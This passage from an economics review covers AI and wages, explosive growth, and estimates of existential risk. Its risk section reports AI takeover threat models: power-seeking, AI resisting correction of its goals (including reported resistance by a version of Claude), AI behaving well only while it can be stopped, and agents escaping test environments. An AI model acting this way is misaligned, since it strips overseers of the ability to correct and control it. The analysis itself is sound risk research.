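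In a made-up example, the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are equal, so Y = 2XS/(X + S), and people supply 10 units of thinking. In the first case, only people can think, so S = 10. In the second, each unit of hardware also runs AI that does one unit of thinking, so S = 10 + X. Pay is the output that one more unit of human thinking adds.

| Hardware | Output if only people think | Pay if only people think | Output if machines think too | Pay if machines think too |
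|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 13 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 18 | 1.65 | 105 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.96 | 1,005 | 0.50 |

If only people can think, their thinking limits production, so multiplying hardware by 100 only doubles output, while pay almost quadruples. If machines can think too, output grows in line with hardware, but pay never rises above 0.50. An economy with 100 units of hardware that then gained thinking machines would produce nearly six times as much, but pay would fall by 73%.

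Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that growth would then rise towards the pace at which firms add computing power, historically 20–30% a year. At 25%, output doubles about every three years. People and machines don't have to be perfect substitutes, but the elasticity of substitution between them has to be above 1, and possibly well above it. The forecast also assumes that energy and other supplies keep up with computing power. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that supplies might not keep up, but add that AI could also speed up research into new sources of energy.

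### The race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how an economy gets from the first situation to the second. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes little computing, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. As computing improves, firms can automate more complex tasks.

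New occupations don't help workers much in this model, because they are made up of small tasks that people have always done. Writing prompts for an AI is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, reading the result and trying again. Once machines can do these underlying tasks, the "reinstatement" that supports wages under partial automation disappears.

Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each automated task than there are workers for each remaining task. With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until firms have automated 10/11 of tasks, or 91%. In an example with that much capital and an elasticity of only 0.2, the wage rises almost sevenfold as automation goes from zero to 83%, then falls by about 85% before automation reaches 91%. A long rise in wages is therefore no evidence that they will stay high under further automation.

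More capital raises the 91% threshold, so investment can postpone or prevent the fall. In Korinek and Suh's main calibration, each unit of capital can eventually produce 0.50 units of output a year. The long-run growth rate of capital is this output, minus 0.10 for depreciation and 0.04 for people's impatience, divided by the utility curvature γ, which they set at 2: (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 18% a year. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

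Suppose that some tasks always remain for people, and that firms automate a constant percentage of them each year. Up to 9% a year, faster automation is better for workers: automating 1% of the remaining tasks raises wages by 2% a year, and automating 9% raises them by 18%. Beyond that, investment can't keep pace. At 12% wages grow by 12% a year, at 17% by only 2%, and above 18% they collapse. (For rates between 9% and 18%, the paper gives a labour share that tends to one. This looks like a slip, because wages there grow more slowly than output, so the share must tend to zero.)

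If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, firms eventually automate them all and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after 5. In both cases, wages fall before automation is complete, and the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In the faster case, wages fall after about three years. With their starting values, the wage drops by 64%, from 1.40 to 0.50. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of human tasks. Wages collapse in this case too, but recover from about the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

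The case for a bound is that human brains are finite. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; revised version published in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026), Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so a machine with all of them could do any new job as well as the old ones. They also point out that high wages encourage automation. Even if robots never got cheaper, rising pay would eventually make them worth building.

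The best argument against a bound is that people may not want machines to do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. But wages would then depend on voters and customers continuing to insist on human workers, even when machines are far cheaper.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

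Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any task, including physical tasks through machines, and that computing power grows without limit. He asks which work people would still do and what it would pay.

The answer depends on whether growth needs the work. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if output can keep growing only when the amount of that work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Other work is "supplementary", because the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it. He suggests this might include crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics.

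He shows that computers eventually do all types of bottleneck work. If only people maintained power stations, maintenance would stand still while everything else expanded, and an extra hour of it would become so valuable that it would be worth switching computers to it. Comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain by specialising, doesn't prevent this, because when one partner is vastly larger, it makes both goods and sets the price at which they trade. People can carry on doing bottleneck work alongside the computers, or move to supplementary work that isn't worth automating.

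If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = p × (Q + Q_H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, Q_H is the computing power needed to replace everyone's labour, and p is what one unit of computing power produces. Before AGI, people and machines multiplied each other's output. Now they simply add up.

A worker's wage equals the computing power needed to replace them in their most demanding task, multiplied by p, the amount each unit of computing power could earn elsewhere. If replacing a bookkeeper takes 50 chips, and each chip could earn $0.60 an hour doing something else, the bookkeeper earns $30 an hour. Nobody would pay more, because 50 chips would do the same work. But the wage doesn't fall to zero, because employing the bookkeeper frees those chips for other work. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than this limit, because otherwise firms would automate it.

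Total pay therefore has a ceiling while output grows with computing power, so the labour share tends to zero, though this may take a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. If that continued, the chips could run as many virtual researchers as there are people in the world, eight billion, in about eight years. With Restrepo's highest figure for the brain, 10^18 operations a second, it would take about sixteen. Once the numbers were equal, labour's share in an economy that already had AGI could be no more than half, and some eight years later it could be no more than 0.1%. But brain estimates are only a rough guide to Q_H, since workers also do physical work.

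How wages change during the transition depends on whether AI learns jobs before or after computing becomes cheap. If AI can do a job but needs more chips than are available, firms automate the job gradually as chips accumulate. Total wages then rise throughout, though some groups are worse off for a time. If chips are plentiful but AI hasn't yet learned the job, firms automate it as soon as AI does. Workers who still have a task that AI can't do may earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly when AI learns the last of their tasks.

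Korinek and Suh, like Restrepo, assume that wages adjust until everyone has work. If the market-clearing wage were below a legal minimum or below what people need to live on, the same models would imply mass unemployment or destitution instead.

### Why workers gain in one model and lose in the other

Restrepo proves that workers as a group can't earn less after AGI than before it. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy, moving workers can't raise total output, so they must already be earning at least that much where they are. The proof covers only total wages, so some workers may still earn less.

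It also depends on his stated assumption that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In his model, the economy before AGI has no computing power or other capital, so workers receive everything it produces. Real workers use machines, buildings and land that mostly belong to others, and after AGI they would have to outbid AI for these resources.

In Korinek and Suh's starting values, each worker uses 4.6 units of capital and produces 2.14 units of output. The wage is 1.40, and each unit of capital earns about 0.16. If full automation arrived overnight, with no new capital, a worker and a unit of capital would each earn 0.50. In a zone without AI, renting 4.6 units of capital for each worker would then cost 2.30, more than the 2.14 the worker could produce. The zone would fail, and workers who owned no capital would earn 64% less than before.

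Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of other scarce things, such as energy. He adds that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land and similar resources would still rise, and that "we" own those resources as well as our labour. This is true of humanity as a whole, but workers who own none of these resources wouldn't receive the income from them.

The 64% is not a reliable forecast, however, because Korinek and Suh assume that a worker and a unit of capital are equally good at every automated task. Trammell and Korinek point out that economic data can't confirm this. The data measure how productive people are when they work alongside machines, but they are consistent with almost any wage once people and machines compete for the same tasks.

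Their own review leaves open whether wages would rise or fall. If machines remain even slightly imperfect substitutes for people, a vast stock of machines makes people more valuable, and wages rise quickly. They compare robots to immigrants. Newcomers with the same skills as natives leave wages unchanged once there is enough capital for everyone, while newcomers with different skills raise natives' total pay. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages depend on which technology improves. As robots get better, investors shift money to them from the equipment that makes people productive. If equipment normally receives a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, human productivity there has to grow more than half as fast as robot productivity to keep wages from falling. If robots improved by 10% a year, for example, people would have to become more than 5% more productive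 each year.

Natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. In Trammell and Korinek's review, wages tend to zero if resources limit production, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and only machines improve. Korinek and Suh find that a resource with a 10% share of income eventually makes labour abundant even if some human tasks always remain. In their simulation with slow, steady automation, wages peak after about ten years. General improvements in technology raise wages. The final wage in their main model stays at 0.50 only because they hold general productivity constant, and AI that speeds up research would raise that wage.

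So wages could exceed today's level after full automation, but neither model gives a strong reason to expect it. A much safer prediction is that wages will be a shrinking share of income.

### Whether growth keeps accelerating

Growth of 18% or 25% a year would be unprecedented, but the rate could stay constant. In explosive growth, the rate keeps rising. In some models, output becomes infinite at a fixed date, which economists call a singularity. Real output can't become infinite, so this result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

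Restrepo expects no explosion in growth even if AI does all research. In his model, new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If each 1% advance in technology makes further progress about 3% harder, so that a doubling makes it eight times as hard, output grows one third faster than computing power. For example, if computing power grows by 30% a year, output grows by 40%. That growth is fast but constant, because the model takes the growth of computing power as given.

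Trammell and Korinek model an economy that can reinvest its output in more machines. For them, the decisive condition is whether machines can replace people in production. If they can, machines build more machines and labour no longer limits growth. If the machines also keep improving, growth accelerates, and a robot population that doubled one year might triple the next. Scarce natural resources can hold growth to a steady rate, but that rate would still be high. Resources receive less than 5% of income today. If capital's share rose from 33% to 95%, technology that improves by 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

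The effect of automating only research is less certain. Trammell and Korinek make the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(−β) × R^λ, where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If AI does all the research but production still needs people, growth explodes only if λ/β is above 1. One estimate of this ratio for the whole economy is about 1/3. Another, which allows for a decline in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew, is 3/5. The ratio may be about 5 for computer chips, and it also seems to be above 1 for AI software.

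The condition is easier to meet if capital can partly replace labour in production. If capital keeps a constant share α of income as it accumulates, λ/β only has to exceed labour's share, 1 − α. A ratio of 1/3 then requires a capital share above two thirds, while a ratio of 3/5 requires a share above 40%, which is roughly capital's share in the United States today. Small differences in these parameters can therefore determine whether growth stays ordinary or becomes explosive.

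*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to several fields of research. Growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the first, progress in one field speeds up research in others, and in the second, higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The simulation does not estimate when that automation would happen.

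Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a single feedback loop would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating at roughly 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements about AI progress, which could accelerate for some time before GDP did.

Such calculations usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges this assumption, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine the results. The article still concludes that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI might suffer less from this limit than people do, since a developer can build one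 larger system instead of many separate ones. But they think research may run short of real-world data. And if innovations arrive too quickly, companies may stop paying for them, because a rival will overtake each new product before it earns back its cost.

Jones's doubts about an explosion come from his "weak links". The calculation behind his 2% gain from unlimited free software also works for other tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, a free and unlimited supply of tasks that account for half of all costs would double output, and tasks that account for 90% would raise it tenfold. Each of these gains happens only once, so for growth to keep accelerating, firms have to keep automating the remaining tasks, and quickly. Davidson and colleagues accept this, finding that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". The disagreement is therefore largely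 about how quickly AI will take over the hardest tasks, which can't be worked out from the algebra.

For workers, it matters more which part of the economy AI automates. If AI takes over research while production still needs people, labour keeps a positive share of income and wages can rise with technology. If machines take over production, labour's share tends to zero whether growth explodes or settles at 18%. Trammell and Korinek describe one exception, in which machines build machines but consumer goods always need people, and labour's share stays constant. They set it aside because it requires an elasticity of exactly 1.

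### Living on capital income

Wages in these models are measured by what they can buy, so they already account for machines making goods cheaper. A wage that falls by 64% buys 64% less, even though the economy produces far more.

If full automation happens overnight in Korinek and Suh's model, output per person rises from 2.14 to 2.80. Someone who owns an average share of the capital, 4.6 units, then receives 0.50 in wages and 2.30 from capital, 31% more in total than before. Someone with the same job, skills and hours but no capital sees their income fall from 1.40 to 0.50.

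Restoring the second person's old income would take 0.90 per person. If only a tiny minority owned capital, this would be 32% of output at first, but about 5% after ten years of growth at about 18% a year. Full automation therefore makes it possible to raise everyone's living standards, and growth makes this easier each year, but the labour market won't do it. People would need to own capital or receive transfers from those who do. Restrepo mentions a universal income as one way to arrange this. Another is to treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share the income from it.

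## Estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe

In the models of full automation, people still own the machines and decide what happens to the output. Safety researchers study how that could stop being true. In most of the scenarios they describe, either AI systems with the wrong goals take control or people deliberately use AI to kill on an enormous scale. Neither has happened, so anyone estimating the probability of either has to rely on argument and judgement rather than counts of past cases.

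### Takeover by misaligned AI

Growiec and Prettner set out the several premises of the argument for AI takeover in order. The first is that someone builds transformative AI. The forecasts they collect for its arrival range from 2027 to 2047. The main reason to doubt those dates is Timothy B. Lee's argument that physical work is much harder to automate than it looks.

For a catastrophe to happen, AI must then end up making the important decisions, which could happen without a revolt. A firm that lets AI decide at machine speed wins customers from a rival whose managers approve every decision. Armies face similar pressure to hand decisions to AI. There is also a technical reason to expect a takeover. A capable system might seek power whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off. Researchers call this "instrumental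 convergence".

But competition also hurts firms whose AI makes expensive mistakes, and governments can require a person to approve the most important decisions. Many AI researchers are also unsure whether AI will seek power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated how likely it was that some leading systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking action to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent rated below an even chance.

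The next premise is that the AI's goals conflict with what is good for people. Growiec and Prettner argue that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and that people can't specify exactly what they want. GDP and reported life satisfaction are rough guides to welfare, but a powerful system told to maximise either might raise it in ways that make people worse off. Training can also give an AI goals its developers never intended. Finally, they argue that developers must succeed at the first critical attempt, because an AI already in control would not let anyone correct it.

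That last step is the most disputed. Developers test many weaker systems before they build one that could take over, and they can fix the faults they find. Their main plan is for each generation of AI to help train and supervise the next. But lessons from weaker systems may not apply to one that could take over, especially if it behaves well only while people can stop it, and experiments on today's systems can't fully settle whether those lessons apply.

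Goals that seem good at first could also lead to harm later. In one of Growiec and Prettner's examples, an AI makes the economy grow quickly, pollution builds up unnoticed, and the AI resists a change of plan when people discover the danger. A system pursuing its current goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them, and researchers observed such resistance in a version of Claude in 2024. The counterargument is that an AI that really cared about people would want to know that its plan was poisoning them. Safety researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it accepts correction, and nobody knows how to guarantee this in a system far more capable than its developers.

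Even a successful takeover might not cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, points out that people live all over the world and don't all depend on the same infrastructure. A process that destroyed the world's institutions would need another mechanism to kill all the survivors. Growiec and Prettner suggest one in which an AI uses ever more energy and eventually leaves too little for people. But permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

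### Deliberate misuse

In the other route, the AI can do exactly what its user wants. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a data centre full of AI biochemists as good as Nobel laureates, which could design a virus ten times as deadly and as virulent as smallpox. For this to become an existential catastrophe, someone has to want it, get access to the AI, make the virus and spread it, and medicine and isolation have to fail almost everywhere.

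Very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves, and developers try to block such requests. But it might take only one person, and the blocks have to work every time. Making the virus is a bigger obstacle. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and that drug design would be easy if a good blueprint were enough (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). This argument is strong for current AI but weaker for a system that could guide a novice through each step and explain what went wrong.

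Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News about a scenario that combines the two routes, in which a superintelligent system tricks a person into making and releasing a virus. The AI would not need its own robots, because people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. AI could also help defenders detect outbreaks and design vaccines, but an attacker chooses when and where to start.

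### A tree with four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner turn the premises about takeover into a formula for p(doom), the informal name for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They use four probabilities:

- p1: transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p2: AI takes over, if transformative AI arrives.
- p3: the AI's goals are misaligned from the start, if it takes over.
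- p4: the AI can't correct its goals when they later go wrong, if they were good at first.

Two branches of the tree end in catastrophe, so

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

If every probability is 0.5, the first branch contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The second contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. The total is 18.75%, or about 19%.

The other branches have different economic outcomes. Without transformative AI, growth stays close to its current rate. If transformative AI arrives and people keep control, growth is faster, but slow human decisions stop it from exploding. Explosive growth benefits people only if AI takes over with good goals and can correct them. The table shows these outcomes for three of Growiec and Prettner's sets of values.

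| p1, p2, p3, p4 | No transformative AI | Faster growth under human control | Growth explosion that benefits people | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

People who held these views would give similar estimates of p(doom). But the first thinks an economy much like today's is most likely, the second expects people to stay in charge of a faster-growing one, and the third expects AI to run one that grows explosively. Growiec and Prettner match the rows to estimates of p(doom) by Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Growiec and Prettner chose the four component values in each row as illustrations, so the values don't show what these people think of any single step. As far as Growiec and Prettner know, nobody has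 asked experts for the components.

The tree also shows what different kinds of safety work could achieve. If every probability starts at 0.5, halving p3, the chance of misalignment at the start, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 18.75% to 15.6%, because more histories go on to face the later danger. It also raises the chance of a beneficial explosion from 6.25% to 9.4%. Halving p2, the chance of takeover, instead lowers the chance of catastrophe to 9.4%, but it also halves the chance of a beneficial explosion.

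This trade-off depends on Growiec and Prettner's assumption that growth can't be explosive while people make the important decisions. But people might set broad goals and limits and let AI manage the details. If this arrangement were fast enough, explosive growth would be possible without a takeover, and the tree would overestimate the risk of such growth.

The tree leaves out misuse, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. An assessor who starts from 18.75% and estimates a 2% chance of a misuse catastrophe in each of the other branches should add 0.02 × 81.25%, for a total of about 20.4%.

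The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known earlier estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered the period to 2070 and multiplied six probabilities:

- It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
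- Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10% the following year. Unlike Growiec and Prettner, he allowed for AI systems that seek power but fail. Their tree can include this possibility only through a lower p2. He had no separate branch for goals that go wrong later and did not model economic growth.

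### What researchers and forecasters think

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers on this question. Grace and colleagues report the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published in six leading conferences and journals. For one question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. Many respondents took both great benefits and extinction seriously. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

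Across all respondents, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a more direct question, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", produced the same median but a mean of 16.2%. The answers to the direct question should have been lower, because it didn't assume that such capable machines would ever exist. A likely explanation is that people give smaller numbers when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes than when they consider one outcome alone.

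Another version asked only about catastrophes caused by people failing to control AI. These are a subset of all AI catastrophes, yet 51% of the people who got this version answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of those who got the general version. Different people answered the two versions, so the gap may be due to chance, but it still suggests that a vivid description of a danger can make it seem more probable.

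AI Impacts collected the answers to its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received replies from about 10% of them and analysed 1,580 of the replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The median answer to the direct question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in opinion can make the median jump from one to the other.

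The disagreement among respondents is more striking than the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field has no consensus for outsiders to rely on. He is right that respondents don't agree on a probability, but concern is not limited to a handful of activists. Across all versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents, or about 760 published AI researchers, gave at least 10%.

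With a response rate of 10%, it matters who replied. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers took part at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't show that worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how large this kind of selection effect can be. The organisers of a Harvard event asked people who had chosen to attend nearly the same question, and the median answer before the event began was around 50%.

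AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at conferences. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. A sample with more company staff might therefore give higher estimates of the risk, unless those staff are also more confident that they can control AI.

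A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers measured what they worry about most, not how likely they think extinction is. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that they are not. But a researcher could put the probability of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, which they see every day.

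Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 superforecasters, along with specialists in several risks, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. These are lower than AI Impacts' results partly because the question had a deadline and didn't count disempowerment. But the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians differ by a factor of about eight even though both groups answered the same question.

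Neither group is clearly more credible. Superforecasters have good track records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. AI experts know the technology better, but people who already fear it may be more likely to specialise in its risks. The group of AI experts was also small, and the 95% confidence interval around their median runs from 0.5% to 10%.

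In March 2026, users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, estimated a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival would not be alive to be penalized.

The newest figures come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 language models from 33 developers the direct AI Impacts question. The models' 10% estimate matches the 2024 median but does not independently confirm it, because language models learn from text that people have written, including earlier surveys and the arguments about them.

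### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from a reference class of millions of similar drivers, but AI takeover has no obvious reference class. It could be grouped with new technologies, none of which has ever caused human extinction, or with cases of a species meeting a more intelligent competitor, where the record is much worse. Geoffrey Hinton also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but added that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

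The criticism is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it applies as much to 0.38% as to 10%. It doesn't justify treating the risk as zero either, because zero is also an estimate. Jones deals with this uncertainty by taking 1% as his benchmark, well below the researchers' medians, and checking how his results change for risks between 0% and 2%. An assessor can do the same to see whether the decision changes within the range.

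Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that the predictions of extinction are too vague to test. Some of the premises behind these predictions are testable, although the final outcome is not, since nobody could observe their own extinction and report it. Researchers can measure whether AI systems resist changes to their goals or break out of test environments, and each result should raise or lower the estimated probability of that premise.

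### How a chain of steps can mislead

Estimates that multiply the probabilities of many steps have a different weakness. If someone gives each of six steps a 60% chance, the result is about 5%, but if they give each step 90%, it is 53%. People who are unsure tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more steps lowers the estimate whether or not the extra steps make the outcome less likely. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

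The same method can make safety look unlikely. Suppose ten companies build dangerous systems and each has a 95% chance of keeping its own under control. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is about 60%.

A subtler mistake is to forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose an assessor can't decide between a pessimist, who puts all four probabilities in Growiec and Prettner's tree at 0.9, and an optimist, who puts them all at 0.1. She enters the average, 0.5, for each and gets 19%. But the pessimist's own total is 80% and the optimist's is 0.2%, so if she thinks each is equally likely to be right, her answer should be 40%. The error is in her inputs, not the tree. Transformative AI is nine times as likely to arrive if the pessimist is right, so its arrival should make her trust the pessimist more, which raises her p2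 from 0.5 to 0.82. Any product of steps is worth checking against whole scenarios like these.

### AI as an ordinary technology, or as certain death

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also question the route to catastrophe itself. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and be careful wherever mistakes are dangerous. In the meantime, people can find faults and build defences that don't depend on the AI having good goals. They also distinguish AI's abilities from the power people choose to give it. Their argument mainly lowers p2 in the tree, and it also lowers p1 for any period of a few decades.

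The expectation that organisations will adopt AI slowly fits hospitals and banks, which can refuse to give AI control until it has proved reliable. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which can use a new system for their own research long before anyone else adopts it. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. People can also misuse AI before slower organisations adopt it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI must spread through the economy before it becomes dangerous.

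At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. According to International Business Times, they argue that AI won't stop improving at the human level and won't keep acting on the goals developers train into it. They add that engineers can't inspect its plans, because they grow the neural network through training instead of designing it. Growiec and Prettner represent this view by setting both p2 and p3 to 1.

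These are serious reasons to expect alignment to be difficult, but catastrophe would be nearly certain only if no training method, supervision or luck would help, and a misaligned AI would always win and always have a reason to kill people. If there were even a 20% chance of avoiding a takeover and, failing that, a 20% chance that the AI's goals were good and stayed good, the probability of catastrophe after superhuman AI arrived would be 64%, which is still terrible but not certain.

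The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Bengio and written by an international panel of experts, treats loss of control as a possibility on which experts disagree widely, and gives no overall probability. Early in the year, it judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to cause such a loss, but were getting better at some of them, such as working without supervision. By September, Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. His assessment followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

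### Period, definition and conditions

Several estimates of AI risk are around 10%, but they cover different outcomes and periods. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 10% is the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. Hinton gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put that ten-year risk at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an estimate from more than 270 experts of a 10% chance that AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. A million deaths would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe, since they would amount to about one in 8,000 of the people now alive.

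Risk estimates for different periods are easier to compare when converted to an annual hazard, h, which is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A 10% risk over ten years corresponds to an h of about 1.05%. If h stayed at that level until 2100, the total risk would be 54%. But h probably wouldn't stay constant. If most of the danger comes in the first years after transformative AI arrives, someone who expects it soon could estimate a 10% risk for the next decade and only a little more for the whole century.

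How catastrophe is defined can matter just as much. Growiec and Prettner list Christiano among the people whose p(doom) is about 50%. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. But he gave only a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most people would die within those ten years. Treating the 46% as his probability of extinction would therefore more than double it.

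An estimate may also assume that transformative AI arrives, or that governments do nothing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An assessor who accepts that figure and sees a 60% chance that neither happens gets a 42% risk from that scenario, and must then add the risk from scenarios with regulation or a slowdown. The 10% estimate that NDTV reports also assumes no further safeguards. Such estimates are partly arguments for safeguards, and someone who believes one may reasonably expect the actual risk to be lower, because other people who believe it may add safeguards.

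## Weighing higher consumption against the risk of extinction

People who agree that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity can still disagree about whether to build it, because they value the gains differently. Economists study this choice by imagining a social planner, who decides for everyone by maximising a stated measure of welfare. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, first circulated as a working paper in 2023) contains the two best-known models of this kind. In both, everyone consumes the same amount, so the planner considers only how much people consume, how long they live and whether humanity survives.

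### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, the planner chooses T, the number of years to run an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g but has an annual hazard h of killing everyone. If humanity survives, each of N people then consumes c = c0·e^(gT) every year for ever. With a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

W = e^(−hT) × N × u(c0·e^(gT)) / ρ

Here e^(−hT) is the probability of surviving, and u(c) is the utility a person gets from a year of consuming c. Being dead has a utility of zero.

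Running the AI a little longer raises each person's utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also destroys utility at the rate h × u(c), because everyone who dies loses all of it. The planner stops when the gain equals the loss. Dividing both by h × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

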